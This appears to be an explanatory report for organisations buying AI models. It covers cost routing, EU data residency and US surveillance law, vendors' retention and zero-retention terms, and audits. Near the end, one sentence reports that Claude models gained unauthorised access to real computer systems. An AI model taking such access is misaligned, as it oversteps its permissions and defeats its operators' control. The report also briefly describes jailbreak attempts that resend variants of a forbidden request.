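Lindy, a start-up that makes AI assistants, reportedly dropped Anthropic's models altogether for DeepSeek V4, according to Sataua (2026) in *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*. The German industrial group Siemens was still experimenting with Chinese models. Sataua gives no savings figures for either company.

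Uber reports that it cut its cost per AI request by 34% and its cost per session by 52%, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Those figures imply about 27% fewer requests per session, so a good part of the saving per session came from fewer requests rather than cheaper ones.

### Which tasks move and which stay

Organisations first give cheaper models short, repetitive work that is easy to check: transcribing and summarising calls, sorting tickets and answering common customer questions. Jerry Tang, whose company Atlas Cloud sells access to many models, told Tan that proprietary models are still best for heavy work such as coding, and for making images and video. Tang has no obvious reason to favour proprietary models, which makes the claim more believable.

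Hard coding tasks tend to stay with expensive models because a cheap model's mistakes take programmers' time to repair, as they did at Pegatron. But some are shifting to cheap models where automatic tests can catch failures. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a router that chooses a model after a program has explored the project's code. It solved 159 of 266 coding tasks at $0.23 per solved task, while the best single model solved 158 at $1.27 each. *SWE-Router* (2026) lets the cheap model work for a few steps, then predicts from its progress whether it will finish. Both methods use more information than the request alone, as Lu and colleagues recommend.

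Long agent jobs also stay on one model because a new model can't use the old one's cache, so switching partway through means paying full price to read everything again. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens of history and writes 500 tokens at each step. On Fable 5.2, a step costs about 4 cents. If the agent switches to GPT-6.2 Sol, the first step costs 20.5 cents and each later one 1.5 cents, so the switch saves money only if at least eight steps remain. AT&T's router takes this into account, but Austin says that ready-made routers usually don't. Published savings can also obscure this cost. *TurnCost* (2026) notes that one router with a reported saving of 71.8% was tested on jobs of only 4 to 12 steps, with no stated price for input.

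### What to measure first

An organisation should first measure the cheap model's success rate on past work from its own files, separately for each type of task, because an average can hide a type on which the model does badly. For the insurer, that means checking the model's results on old motor, property and injury claims separately. The organisation also needs the cost per finished task on each route and an estimate of what an undetected error costs.

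The hardest number to get is how many errors the check misses, because people can only find out by reading a random sample of the answers it accepted. If they read 300 and find no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%. The insurer needs a rate below one in 1,000, and confirming that would take about 3,000 summaries with no errors. At 20 minutes and $15 each, the review would cost $45,000, or nearly nine months of the cascade's savings, and the insurer would have to repeat much of it after changing the model or the instructions. Keeping injury claims on the expensive model and moving only the simplest property claims would be cheaper to justify, because a mistake about a burst pipe usually costs much less than $50 to put right.

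## What does data residency guarantee?

When the insurer sends an injury claim to an outside model, the vendor receives a doctor's report. Many vendors now offer data residency, a commitment to keep such text in a named place like the EU. The commitment covers where the vendor's machines are, but usually not who can access them from elsewhere or which country's courts can order the vendor to hand over the data on them.

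### Following one prompt from a hospital

Suppose a hospital in Lyon buys ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for large organisations, and chooses Europe for both storage and processing. A doctor uploads a patient's discharge letter as a PDF and asks for a summary. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, the letter takes this route:

1. The doctor logs in, and OpenAI's systems check the account and route the request. Both steps may happen outside Europe.
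2. Ordinary processors extract the text from the PDF. This may also happen outside Europe, so the letter can leave the region before the model reads it.
3. The model reads the text and writes the summary on AI chips in Europe.
4. OpenAI saves the letter, the conversation and the backups in Europe.
5. If ChatGPT searches the web or uses a connected app, some of the text may go to another company, which handles it under its own terms.

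OpenAI deletes temporary copies outside the region once it no longer needs them. The hospital could avoid the second step by extracting the text itself and pasting it in.

Four separate questions arise along this route, and the residency setting answers only some of them.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Answer for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the vendor store the data? | Where the disks and backups are | Europe |
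| Where does the vendor process the data? | Where the machines that handle the text are | The model runs in Europe; other steps may happen elsewhere |
| Who can reach the data remotely? | Which staff and subcontractors have access, and where they work | The residency setting does not settle this |
| Whose courts can order disclosure? | Which countries' laws bind the vendor and its parent company | European and American courts |

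Remote access matters because an engineer in California can read a file stored in Frankfurt. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats such access by a company outside Europe as a transfer of data. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data stored outside China.

### What European privacy law requires

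The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but does not require the data to stay there. The easiest legal basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, the EU's formal finding that another country protects personal data to an "essentially equivalent" standard (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining data adequacy*). Without one, a company can use standard contractual clauses, which are terms the European Commission has approved. National law can be stricter. France requires companies that host patients' records for hospitals to hold a special certificate, which since a 2024 revision has required storage within the EEA.

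The EU's Court of Justice annulled two data-transfer agreements with the United States, Safe Harbour in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. It did so because of American surveillance law and the lack of legal remedies for Europeans, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. Noyb is the campaign group of Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who brought both cases.

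The current agreement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023. It covers only American companies that sign up, so the hospital has to check that its vendor is on the list. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Philippe Latombe, the French MP who brought that case, has appealed to the Court of Justice, which has not yet ruled.

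The framework was weakened further on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework, and the EU's treaties require oversight of data protection to be independent. Noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the EU's decision and argues that the whole structure has collapsed. In July the European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to review the framework. Schrems told the trade association IAPP in August that a new challenge was being drafted.

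Officials on both sides disagree with noyb. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission, quoted by Duball, says the ruling mainly affects the framework's commercial side, not the rules on government access. That distinction has some force, because government access brought down the two earlier agreements. But noyb points out that the body that hears Europeans' complaints about American surveillance is part of the US Justice Department. Its independence comes from an executive order, which a president can change. The General Court accepted that body in 2025, before the *Slaughter* ruling.

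A buyer signing a three-year contract should therefore plan for the framework to end during the term. It could fall back on standard contractual clauses, which Klingvall says the ruling does not affect. But these clauses offer weaker protection than they appear to. When the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield in 2020, it let the clauses stand but told companies to check whether the destination country's law undermines them, which raises the same questions about surveillance. Processing in Europe reduces the problem because less data crosses the Atlantic.

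### What American authorities can order

Storing data in Europe does not exempt an American vendor from two US laws. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from technology companies under US jurisdiction, even if the data are on servers abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies demand the communications of foreigners outside the United States, usually in secret. A French Senate summary of these laws also lists China's national intelligence law, because it obliges Chinese companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

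On 10 June 2025 (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025), a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without the French authorities' consent. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he replied that he could not guarantee this under oath, but that no such transfer had ever happened. Microsoft can refuse formally unfounded requests but must comply with valid ones. It wants to tell the customer about a request, but must first ask the American authorities for permission.

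Eleven months later an inquiry in the lower house put similar questions to Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. The chair was Latombe, whose appeal against the data framework was pending. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records what the witnesses said under oath:

- Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that a CLOUD Act demand for the content of files needs a judge and probable cause to expect evidence of a serious crime. Microsoft challenges demands in court. It had never handed over data from a European public administration, and had done so for one private company in three years.
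- Arnaud David of AWS said that no request had led the company to give the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States, and that this count included secret requests.
- Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said that the company obeys judges in every country where it operates. On FISA orders, US law lets it publish only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and its French staff know nothing more precise.

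The committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked several times whether a company that had lost every appeal would have to hand over the data. De Bilbao offered a fuller answer in writing, and Chatelain took the lack of a plain "no" as a "yes". Latombe doubted that any company could count secret orders exactly. This doubt is reasonable because managers in France might not know about an order that their American colleagues had to keep secret.

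The testimony suggests that the legal duty exists, but that American authorities have rarely used it against European organisations. They are unlikely to seek a hospital's discharge letters, for example. The risk is higher for an organisation in conflict with the US government, and Chatelain cited the American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court as a reason to worry.

A 2023 EU regulation gives member states' authorities a similar power to order a cloud company to produce electronic evidence, wherever the company keeps it. De Lescazes told the committee that Google receives nearly 15,000 requests a year in France and answers about 80% of them. An organisation that runs its own model still has to obey its own country's courts, but it receives the order itself and can contest it.

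De Bilbao also said that Microsoft cannot hand over readable data if the customer holds the encryption keys. Holding the keys works well for an archive but less well for AI, because a model has to read the discharge letter unencrypted to summarise it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting the text only inside a sealed part of the chip. The hospital would need that protection on the machines that run the model as well as on those that store its files.

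### What the vendors' residency terms cover

OpenAI began offering data storage in Europe in February 2025. It extended storage to more regions that November, but the United States was still the only region where customers could choose to have models run, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*. A year later, OpenAI also offers this choice in Europe and the United Arab Emirates.

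OpenAI's data residency guarantee is weaker for British customers than for French ones. OpenAI stores British customers' data in the United Kingdom but does not promise to process it there. The same applies in Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

| Service | Storage | Where the model runs | Extra price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Ten regions | Europe, the US or the UAE on request | 10% for eligible models released since 5 March 2026 |
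| ChatGPT Enterprise and Education | The same ten regions | The same three regions | None |
| Anthropic's API | The US only | The US on request, otherwise anywhere | 10% for US-only processing |
| Models through AWS | The customer's chosen region | One region, a group of regions such as the EU, or worldwide | None for staying within a group, though some models cost less worldwide |

Eligibility for data residency under OpenAI's API terms depends on the model. OpenAI lists four recent models that run in Europe with its standard, slower and overnight services: the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-6.1, and the Sol and Luna versions of GPT-6. The more capable GPT-6 Astra is not among them, and its fastest mode runs only in the United States or worldwide. The UAE list is shorter and consists of older models. European customers must also sign a contract amendment and get OpenAI's approval for special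 controls on how it monitors and stores their text.

OpenAI's commitment covers "customer content", such as prompts and answers, but not "system data", such as billing records, usage statistics and support requests. System data also include any template that a customer's software supplies to set the layout of the answer, so a hospital's programmers should keep patients' details out of the template. They also need to send each request to the right web address, because OpenAI can process a request from a project with no set region anywhere unless the software uses the European address.

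ChatGPT's data residency does not cover trial versions of new features, custom assistants made by outside developers or the web version of OpenAI's coding agent. Changes to the processing region apply only to new conversations.

A European hospital that buys directly from Anthropic can't require its data to stay in Europe. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, API customers can limit processing to the United States or let Anthropic run the model anywhere, but their data can be stored only in the United States. The US-only limit on processing works only for Claude 4.6 and later models. It covers only the model itself, so if Claude reads a file in Slack or Google Drive, that service handles the data on its own machines, according to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*.

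Anthropic advertises "regional data residency and inference" on *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*. To get this in Europe, customers have to buy Claude through one of the large cloud companies. AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends processing within a group of regions for customers with obligations such as the GDPR, and within a single region for those with the strictest rules. Not every model is available in every region.

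Microsoft finished its "EU Data Boundary" in 2025. De Bilbao said it aimed to store and process customers' data within the EU and the neighbouring EFTA countries. Customers using AI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud also have to pick the right type of deployment, because some types let requests go anywhere in the world. Claude on Azure costs 10% more for processing within the American zone. Google told the committee that its customers choose where their data are kept and which controls apply. Its documentation warned in 2025 that requests to its "global" address could run in any region, so the processing location also depends on which address the customer uses.

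The surcharges are small compared with the cost of the alternatives. With a 10% surcharge, the insurer's monthly bill for GPT-6 Luna would rise from $100 to $110, and an $8,000 bill for a frontier model would rise to $8,800. Running a large model on eight rented chips would cost about $40,000. European processing is a cheap way to reduce transfers if it is available for the model the buyer wants, but it does not reduce exposure to the CLOUD Act.

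### Sovereign clouds and European suppliers

A sovereign cloud aims to protect data from remote access and foreign courts, which data residency alone does not guarantee. France has the strictest established standard, a security qualification called SecNumCloud. Google cannot obtain it because it is American-owned, so it licensed its technology to S3NS, a company that can. S3NS belongs to the French defence group Thales, and Google has an observer's seat there with no vote or veto. Orange and Capgemini set up a similar company, Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology on machines that have no connection to Microsoft's public cloud.

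AWS chose a different design for its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 with its own data centres, European staff and more than 100 services, including AI. AWS says the cloud would keep working if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. This is a strong response to concerns about remote access, but the legal question that Chatelain asked remains because AWS is still an American company.

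A proposed EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, offers a useful scale for comparing these designs. It would set four levels of assurance for public buyers, from "basic data localisation" to full insulation from foreign control, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* gives the steps:

| Level | What the supplier has to show |
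|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU |
| 2 | Independence from countries outside the EU |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff |
| 4 | A transparent supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU |

An ordinary residency option from an American vendor would reach level 1 at most. The higher levels are hard to reach because the technology comes from few places. S3NS took about five years to qualify, and its qualification covers computing infrastructure and development platforms but not ready-made applications. S3NS also depends on Google for new software. According to de Lescazes, the French security agency ANSSI has said that no cloud service is entirely French.

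A sovereign cloud does not guarantee access to the best models, either. A hospital can use the leading proprietary models on a French-owned cloud only if their developers agree to supply them. It can run an open-weight model without asking its developer, but that model will be somewhat weaker.

Mistral, a French developer, sells some proprietary models and publishes the weights of others. A hospital that buys directly from Mistral has a provider with no American parent company. But Microsoft and AWS also sell Mistral's models, and a hospital that buys one through Azure is still a customer of an American company. Even with a direct contract, the hospital should ask whose data centres Mistral uses to run the service. The hospital also gives up some quality, since Mistral makes none of the leading models.

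### The same DeepSeek model by different routes

Where a model's developer is located matters only if the developer receives the data. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights, so anyone can use them in several ways, some of which send no data to DeepSeek.

| Route | Who receives the hospital's text | Whose authorities can demand it from that company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or API | DeepSeek, in China | China's |
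| An American hosting firm, such as Fireworks | The American firm | The United States', and those of any country where it operates |
| A European-owned host with machines in Europe | The European firm | The host's own country's, and other EU states' |
| The hospital's own machines | Nobody outside the hospital | Not applicable; the hospital answers to its own courts |

Under DeepSeek's privacy policy in early 2025, users' data was stored on servers in China, which has no adequacy decision from the EU. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the Garante called the reply wholly inadequate and ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

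The order concerned DeepSeek's handling of data, not the weights it had published. An Italian hospital could still download the same model and run it on its own servers without sending patient data to China. It would also have to check the software around the model, because an agent that searches the web sends its search terms to an outside service, and some programs report usage to their makers. Blocking the machine's outgoing connections prevents both.

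American organisations face a similar rule. Since 8 April 2025 the US Justice Department has restricted deals that give China, Russia, Iran and three other countries, or companies linked to them, access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The threshold is more than 10,000 people within a year for health or financial records, and as low as 100 people for human genetic data. The rule applies even if the organisation has encrypted the data or removed the names.

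The rule bans selling such data to these buyers. It allows service contracts only under security requirements meant to keep the foreign company from reading the data. An American hospital that wanted to use DeepSeek's API to summarise 20,000 patients' letters could hardly meet those requirements, since the model has to read each letter. If the hospital ran the downloaded model on its own machines, DeepSeek would have no access to the records, so the restriction on service contracts would not apply.

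### How often residency decides a purchase

Buyers' behaviour is better evidence here than their opinions, and it is mixed. Latombe told the hearing that AWS, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European cloud market, eight years after the CLOUD Act passed. Most European organisations have therefore accepted American jurisdiction for their ordinary data. But the SecNumCloud rules shut Google out of the French market for sensitive public data, and the company spent years helping Thales build an alternative.

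An analyst in *OpenAI expands data residency for enterprise customers* thought that most private companies in regulated industries care mainly about where a vendor stores their data, not where it briefly processes the data. The analyst expected defence and government agencies to object to even brief processing in the United States. This is one person's opinion from 2025, but OpenAI added European processing within the following year, which suggests that enough customers wanted more than local storage.

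Surveys on data residency often come from companies that sell storage or hosting. They tend to measure whether managers worry about sovereignty, but managers who worry may still sign with Microsoft. A more useful survey would cover which contracts companies rejected or postponed because of data location, and what they bought instead.

Vendors' terms can also cause delay. A European customer of OpenAI's API has to apply, win approval and sign an amendment before it can process files in the region. Some choices are also hard to undo. OpenAI offers new ChatGPT Enterprise and Education customers a choice of storage region, and Anthropic does not let a customer change a workspace's storage location after creating it. A hospital or insurer that runs its trial on the default settings may have to set up the service again and repeat its legal review before it can use real patients' letters.

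## What do vendors promise about handling data safely, and can customers check?

Choosing a region determines where a hospital's letters go. The rest of the contract covers whether the vendor can train on them, how long it keeps them, which of its staff may read them and what it owes the hospital if they leak. The big vendors promise similar things, but their exceptions differ, and in 2026 some of the widest exceptions applied to the strongest models.

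### Training on customers' data

Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on text sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Google promises not to train or fine-tune models on customers' data without their permission, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Anthropic goes further, writing in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will".

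These promises cover business accounts. On a personal ChatGPT account, a setting controls whether OpenAI can use the chats for training, so the protection for the doctor's letter depends on which account the doctor uses.

Customers can hardly test a vendor's promise not to train on their data. The insurer could add a made-up claimant with an unusual name to its files and ask next year's models about that person. A correct answer would be strong evidence of training, but a wrong one would prove little, because models don't repeat most of the text they train on.

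Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that many security experts think a vendor could learn how its customers work without training on their text. In July the heads of Microsoft and the software company Palantir both warned businesses that AI labs could absorb their know-how. Both companies sell their own AI products, so they gain from the warning.

### Retention, human review and zero data retention

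Vendors keep customers' text for a while to look for misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps API text for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs the text to protect its services or other people. Some features, including file uploads and fine-tuning, store text until the customer deletes it.

Under zero data retention, the vendor stores neither prompts nor answers once it has responded. OpenAI offers this only to customers it approves, and with several exceptions:

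- OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff review them.
- Prompt caching can leave an encrypted, processed form of the text on the chip's machine for up to 24 hours.
- Requests that run in the background leave the answer on disk for about ten minutes.
- Outside services that the model calls follow their own retention rules.
- File uploads, fine-tuning, stored conversations and batch processing are not eligible.

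The insurer wanted to run its summaries overnight at a discount, but OpenAI's API excludes batch processing from zero retention, so the insurer would have to give up zero retention to get the discount.

Google's terms have similar gaps. Google stores queries for up to three days when a model uses Google Search to support its answers, and stores the text for 30 days when the model uses Google Maps. Customers can avoid this storage only by not using these features.

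### Are the strongest models available with zero retention?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and began requiring customers to let their text be stored. The rule in Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies to Fable, the restricted Mythos models and later versions of both. On every platform that sells these models, Anthropic or the cloud company keeps prompts and answers for about 30 days.

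Anthropic retains data from Covered Models because some attacks show up only across many requests, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one works, and a filter that checks each request separately can miss the pattern. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

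The research firm Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, describes the rule as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements. Customers kept those agreements for older models but could not move to the newest one on the same terms. The change was larger for customers who bought Claude through Amazon. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), their text had always stayed within AWS, but Fable 5 required them to share it with Anthropic for 30 days. AWS has since dropped the sharing requirement. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the text and its own staff may review it.

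Large customers objected quickly. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of the release. Microsoft was selling the same model to its own customers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees to Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. A consultant told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction", an account made more believable by the consultant's firm working closely with Anthropic.

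In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests. The customer stores the text, OpenAI's software examines it, and OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of any alert.

Anthropic then announced a similar scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. The customer keeps the logs in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans them, and alerts go to the customer's security team. Anthropic doesn't charge for the scheme, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage. Anthropic plans to introduce it in phases, starting this autumn. Until it is ready, selected customers can use Fable with zero retention for internal work. On AWS, that arrangement lasts through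 31 December 2026 for Fable 5 and 5.1, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of Amazon's announcement.

| Where the customer buys | Model | Usual retention | Can the customer get zero retention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | GPT Astra | Up to 30 days | Yes, with OpenAI's approval and on eligible features |
| Anthropic's API | Claude Fable | At least 30 days | Only selected customers, for a limited time |
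| AWS | Claude Fable | Up to 30 days, within AWS | Only selected customers, for a limited time |
| Google Cloud | Claude Fable or GPT Astra | Up to 30 days | Only if the developer approves |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 4 Argon, standard version | Suspicious prompts only, for up to 90 days | Yes, with the right contract and settings |

The Google rows come from Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring rules. Google can log suspicious Gemini prompts from customers on its standard online terms, but by default it exempts those with a negotiated master agreement, which smaller hospitals are less likely to have. The 30-day rule also covers GPT Luna, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, so an insurer that wants zero retention for Luna may find it easier to buy from OpenAI directly.

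Vendors' pages can also contradict each other. Google's rules require customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's page, the data stays in Google's cloud. One page is probably out of date, and a hospital should get the answer in writing before it sends any letters.

OpenAI's promise also has exceptions. It reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice. It could then store that customer's text in encrypted form, without human review. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it could also keep text that its software flags and let staff read it.

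### How a court overrode the deletion promises

Most retention promises have an exception for legal duties. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted to search them for evidence of copyright infringement (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*).

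According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the court order to preserve user data covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version or API customers with zero retention. Enterprise customers depended on the court, which clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded them. Zero-retention customers were safer because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. If a small clinic had used the Team plan, OpenAI would have kept its deleted chats indefinitely without breaking its contract.

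OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the publishers, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI still had to hold the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts that the two sides had agreed on.

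The publishers then obtained a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, before the order existed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded business and API customers. A second judge upheld their demand on 5 January 2026. OpenAI has to remove identifying details first, but a long conversation about an unusual illness could still identify someone. In March the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

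*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) explains that OpenAI had the 20 million chats because it keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business. Routine storage therefore exposed more text to the publishers than the preservation order did. A short retention period protects a buyer better than a vendor's promise to fight demands in court.

### Breach notice, health data and copyright

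Anthropic promises to notify customers of a breach according to their agreements and its data-processing addendum, so a hospital has to look in the addendum for the deadline. The GDPR requires a vendor to tell its customer about a breach "without undue delay", and the hospital then usually has 72 hours to tell its regulator. A fixed deadline in the contract is better than "without undue delay", because the hospital has few ways of discovering a leak on the vendor's machines.

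The US health-privacy law HIPAA requires a vendor that handles patients' records for a hospital to sign a business associate agreement. OpenAI signs these agreements, but they don't cover every feature. They exclude live web search, but cover a version that searches only stored pages if the project has zero retention. Anthropic likewise limits which setups can use Fable under such an agreement. Even if its vendor had signed a US agreement, the hospital in Lyon would still need a GDPR data-processing contract and a host with the French health-data certificate.

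A copyright indemnity is a promise to defend a customer, and pay the damages, if somebody sues over text or images the model produced. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all introduced one for business customers between late 2023 and early 2024. These promises usually exclude customers who supplied the infringing material themselves, switched off the vendor's filters or knew the output was a copy. An indemnity matters little for summaries of discharge letters, but a company that publishes AI-written software or advertising may value it highly.

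### What a customer can check

Customers can most easily check their own settings. On AWS, a hospital can set its account to zero retention, and AWS will then block any request to a model that requires storage. An administrator can also stop other staff from changing the setting. It covers only one region at a time, so a hospital that sets it in Paris and later starts using Frankfurt has to set it again there. These controls protect against a careless employee, but the hospital still relies on AWS to honour them.

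A SOC 2 report gives customers some evidence of how safely a vendor handles data. An independent accountant examines the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is always included, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. To test this, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left and check whether the company closed their accounts on time.

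The auditor doesn't test whether the model's answers are correct, or whether a hidden instruction in a letter can trick it. The auditor tests a promise not to train on customer data only if the vendor has a control for it within the report's scope. The hospital should ask for the full report, usually available under a confidentiality agreement, and check which services it covers, which tests failed and which subcontractors it leaves out.

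ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Before certifying an organisation, an auditor checks that it has made people responsible for AI risks, assesses those risks, keeps records and corrects problems. Costa cites surveys suggesting that a large majority of organisations plan to seek certification. The certificate is evidence that a company manages AI in an organised way, but it does not certify that a particular model is safe or that the vendor deleted a particular document.

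Confidential computing can give a customer direct evidence, through a process called attestation:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The hospital's software sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint, and the number shows that the reply is fresh.
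4. The hospital checks the signature with the manufacturer, and compares the fingerprint with that of a version it trusts.
5. If both match, the hospital encrypts the letter so that only the sealed part of that machine can open it.

This proves which software handled the letter, but not that the software is safe. If the vendor keeps its code secret, the fingerprint helps only if an inspector whom the hospital trusts has examined that version. The hardware has weaknesses too. In 2025 academic researchers extracted signing keys from server processors by attaching a device to their memory, an attack called TEE.fail that requires physical access to the machine.

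Customer-held encryption keys stop a vendor's staff from opening stored logs, but at Google these keys don't cover abuse-monitoring logs.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they add when a model has them. These frameworks mostly concern large-scale harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and do little to help a hospital keep patients' letters private. They can also reduce the hospital's privacy, since Anthropic's 30-day rule applies when a model crosses a capability threshold.

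Outside reviewers can examine things that customers can't. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it later said it planned an independent review with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. But the developer usually decides how much access reviewers get, and a review may cover only one problem at one point in time.

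### What happens to the promises when an organisation downloads a model

Some of these promises become unnecessary if the hospital runs an open-weight model itself, and others have nobody behind them.

| Promise | Vendor's service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the data | The vendor's word | Unnecessary, since the developer never receives the text |
| Deletion | The vendor's schedule and exceptions | The hospital's own schedule, including for logs its software writes |
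| Monitoring for misuse | The vendor's systems, sometimes with human review | None, unless the hospital builds it |
| Breach notice | The vendor must tell the hospital | The hospital must discover the breach itself |
| Copyright indemnity | Common in business contracts | None under common open licences, which offer the model "as is" |

If a hosting firm runs the open-weight model, the hospital needs a contract with that firm on the same points. A small host may not offer the same terms as a large cloud company. Rob Gregory, the security chief of the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that companies running their own models are "trading control for responsibility".

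### Do buyers pay for safety they cannot see?

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes the underlying problem using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

Suppose half of all AI vendors handle data carefully and half carelessly. A careful service is worth 10 cents a file to the insurer and costs the vendor 8.5 cents. A careless one is worth 6 cents and costs 5. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it will pay at most 8 cents, the average value, and careful vendors will lose money. They will leave the market or become careless, and the insurer will then pay at most 6 cents. Careful service will no longer be on sale, even though it is worth 1.5 cents a file more to the insurer than it costs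 to provide.

Akerlof also discussed remedies such as guarantees, brand names and licensing, which later economists developed. Grossman (1981) argued that if sellers can prove their quality, the good ones will, and buyers will suspect those who stay silent. A clean SOC 2 report works this way. Klein and Leffler (1981) argued that a seller who earns enough from repeat customers won't risk losing them by cheating. The risk of fines and claims for damages also discourages vendors from misusing patients' data.

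The reaction to Anthropic's retention rule supports these replies, but only for promises that buyers can see. After Anthropic published the rule, big customers objected and a competitor used it in its marketing. Within about three months, Anthropic had offered selected customers a way round the rule. The banks and large companies that helped design the new scheme had security teams and spent enough to get Anthropic's attention. A clinic with neither advantage would have benefited mainly from their complaints. The dispute did not stop Anthropic's growth, as a larger share of Ramp's customers paid the company in October than in April.

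Customers are unlikely to get a vendor to correct a broken promise that they can't check. If a vendor secretly trained on their text, they wouldn't know to object until somebody leaked it. Akerlof's model predicts that buyers will discount promises they can't check, and some do, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Forlini found companies looking at open-weight models because they wanted control that didn't depend on a vendor's word. But careful vendors have not left the market, and many buyers accept the promises as they stand.

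The retention dispute also involved protecting people other than the customer, which the lemons argument doesn't cover. Anthropic stored text partly to prevent harmful misuse of its models, and customers objected because they carried the privacy risk. Even a buyer who could observe everything might pay too little for protections that mostly benefit other people.

A better test would compare prices for the same open-weight model at hosts with and without outside audits. Because the weights are identical, much of the price difference that remains after allowing for speed and reliability would reflect what buyers pay for assurance.

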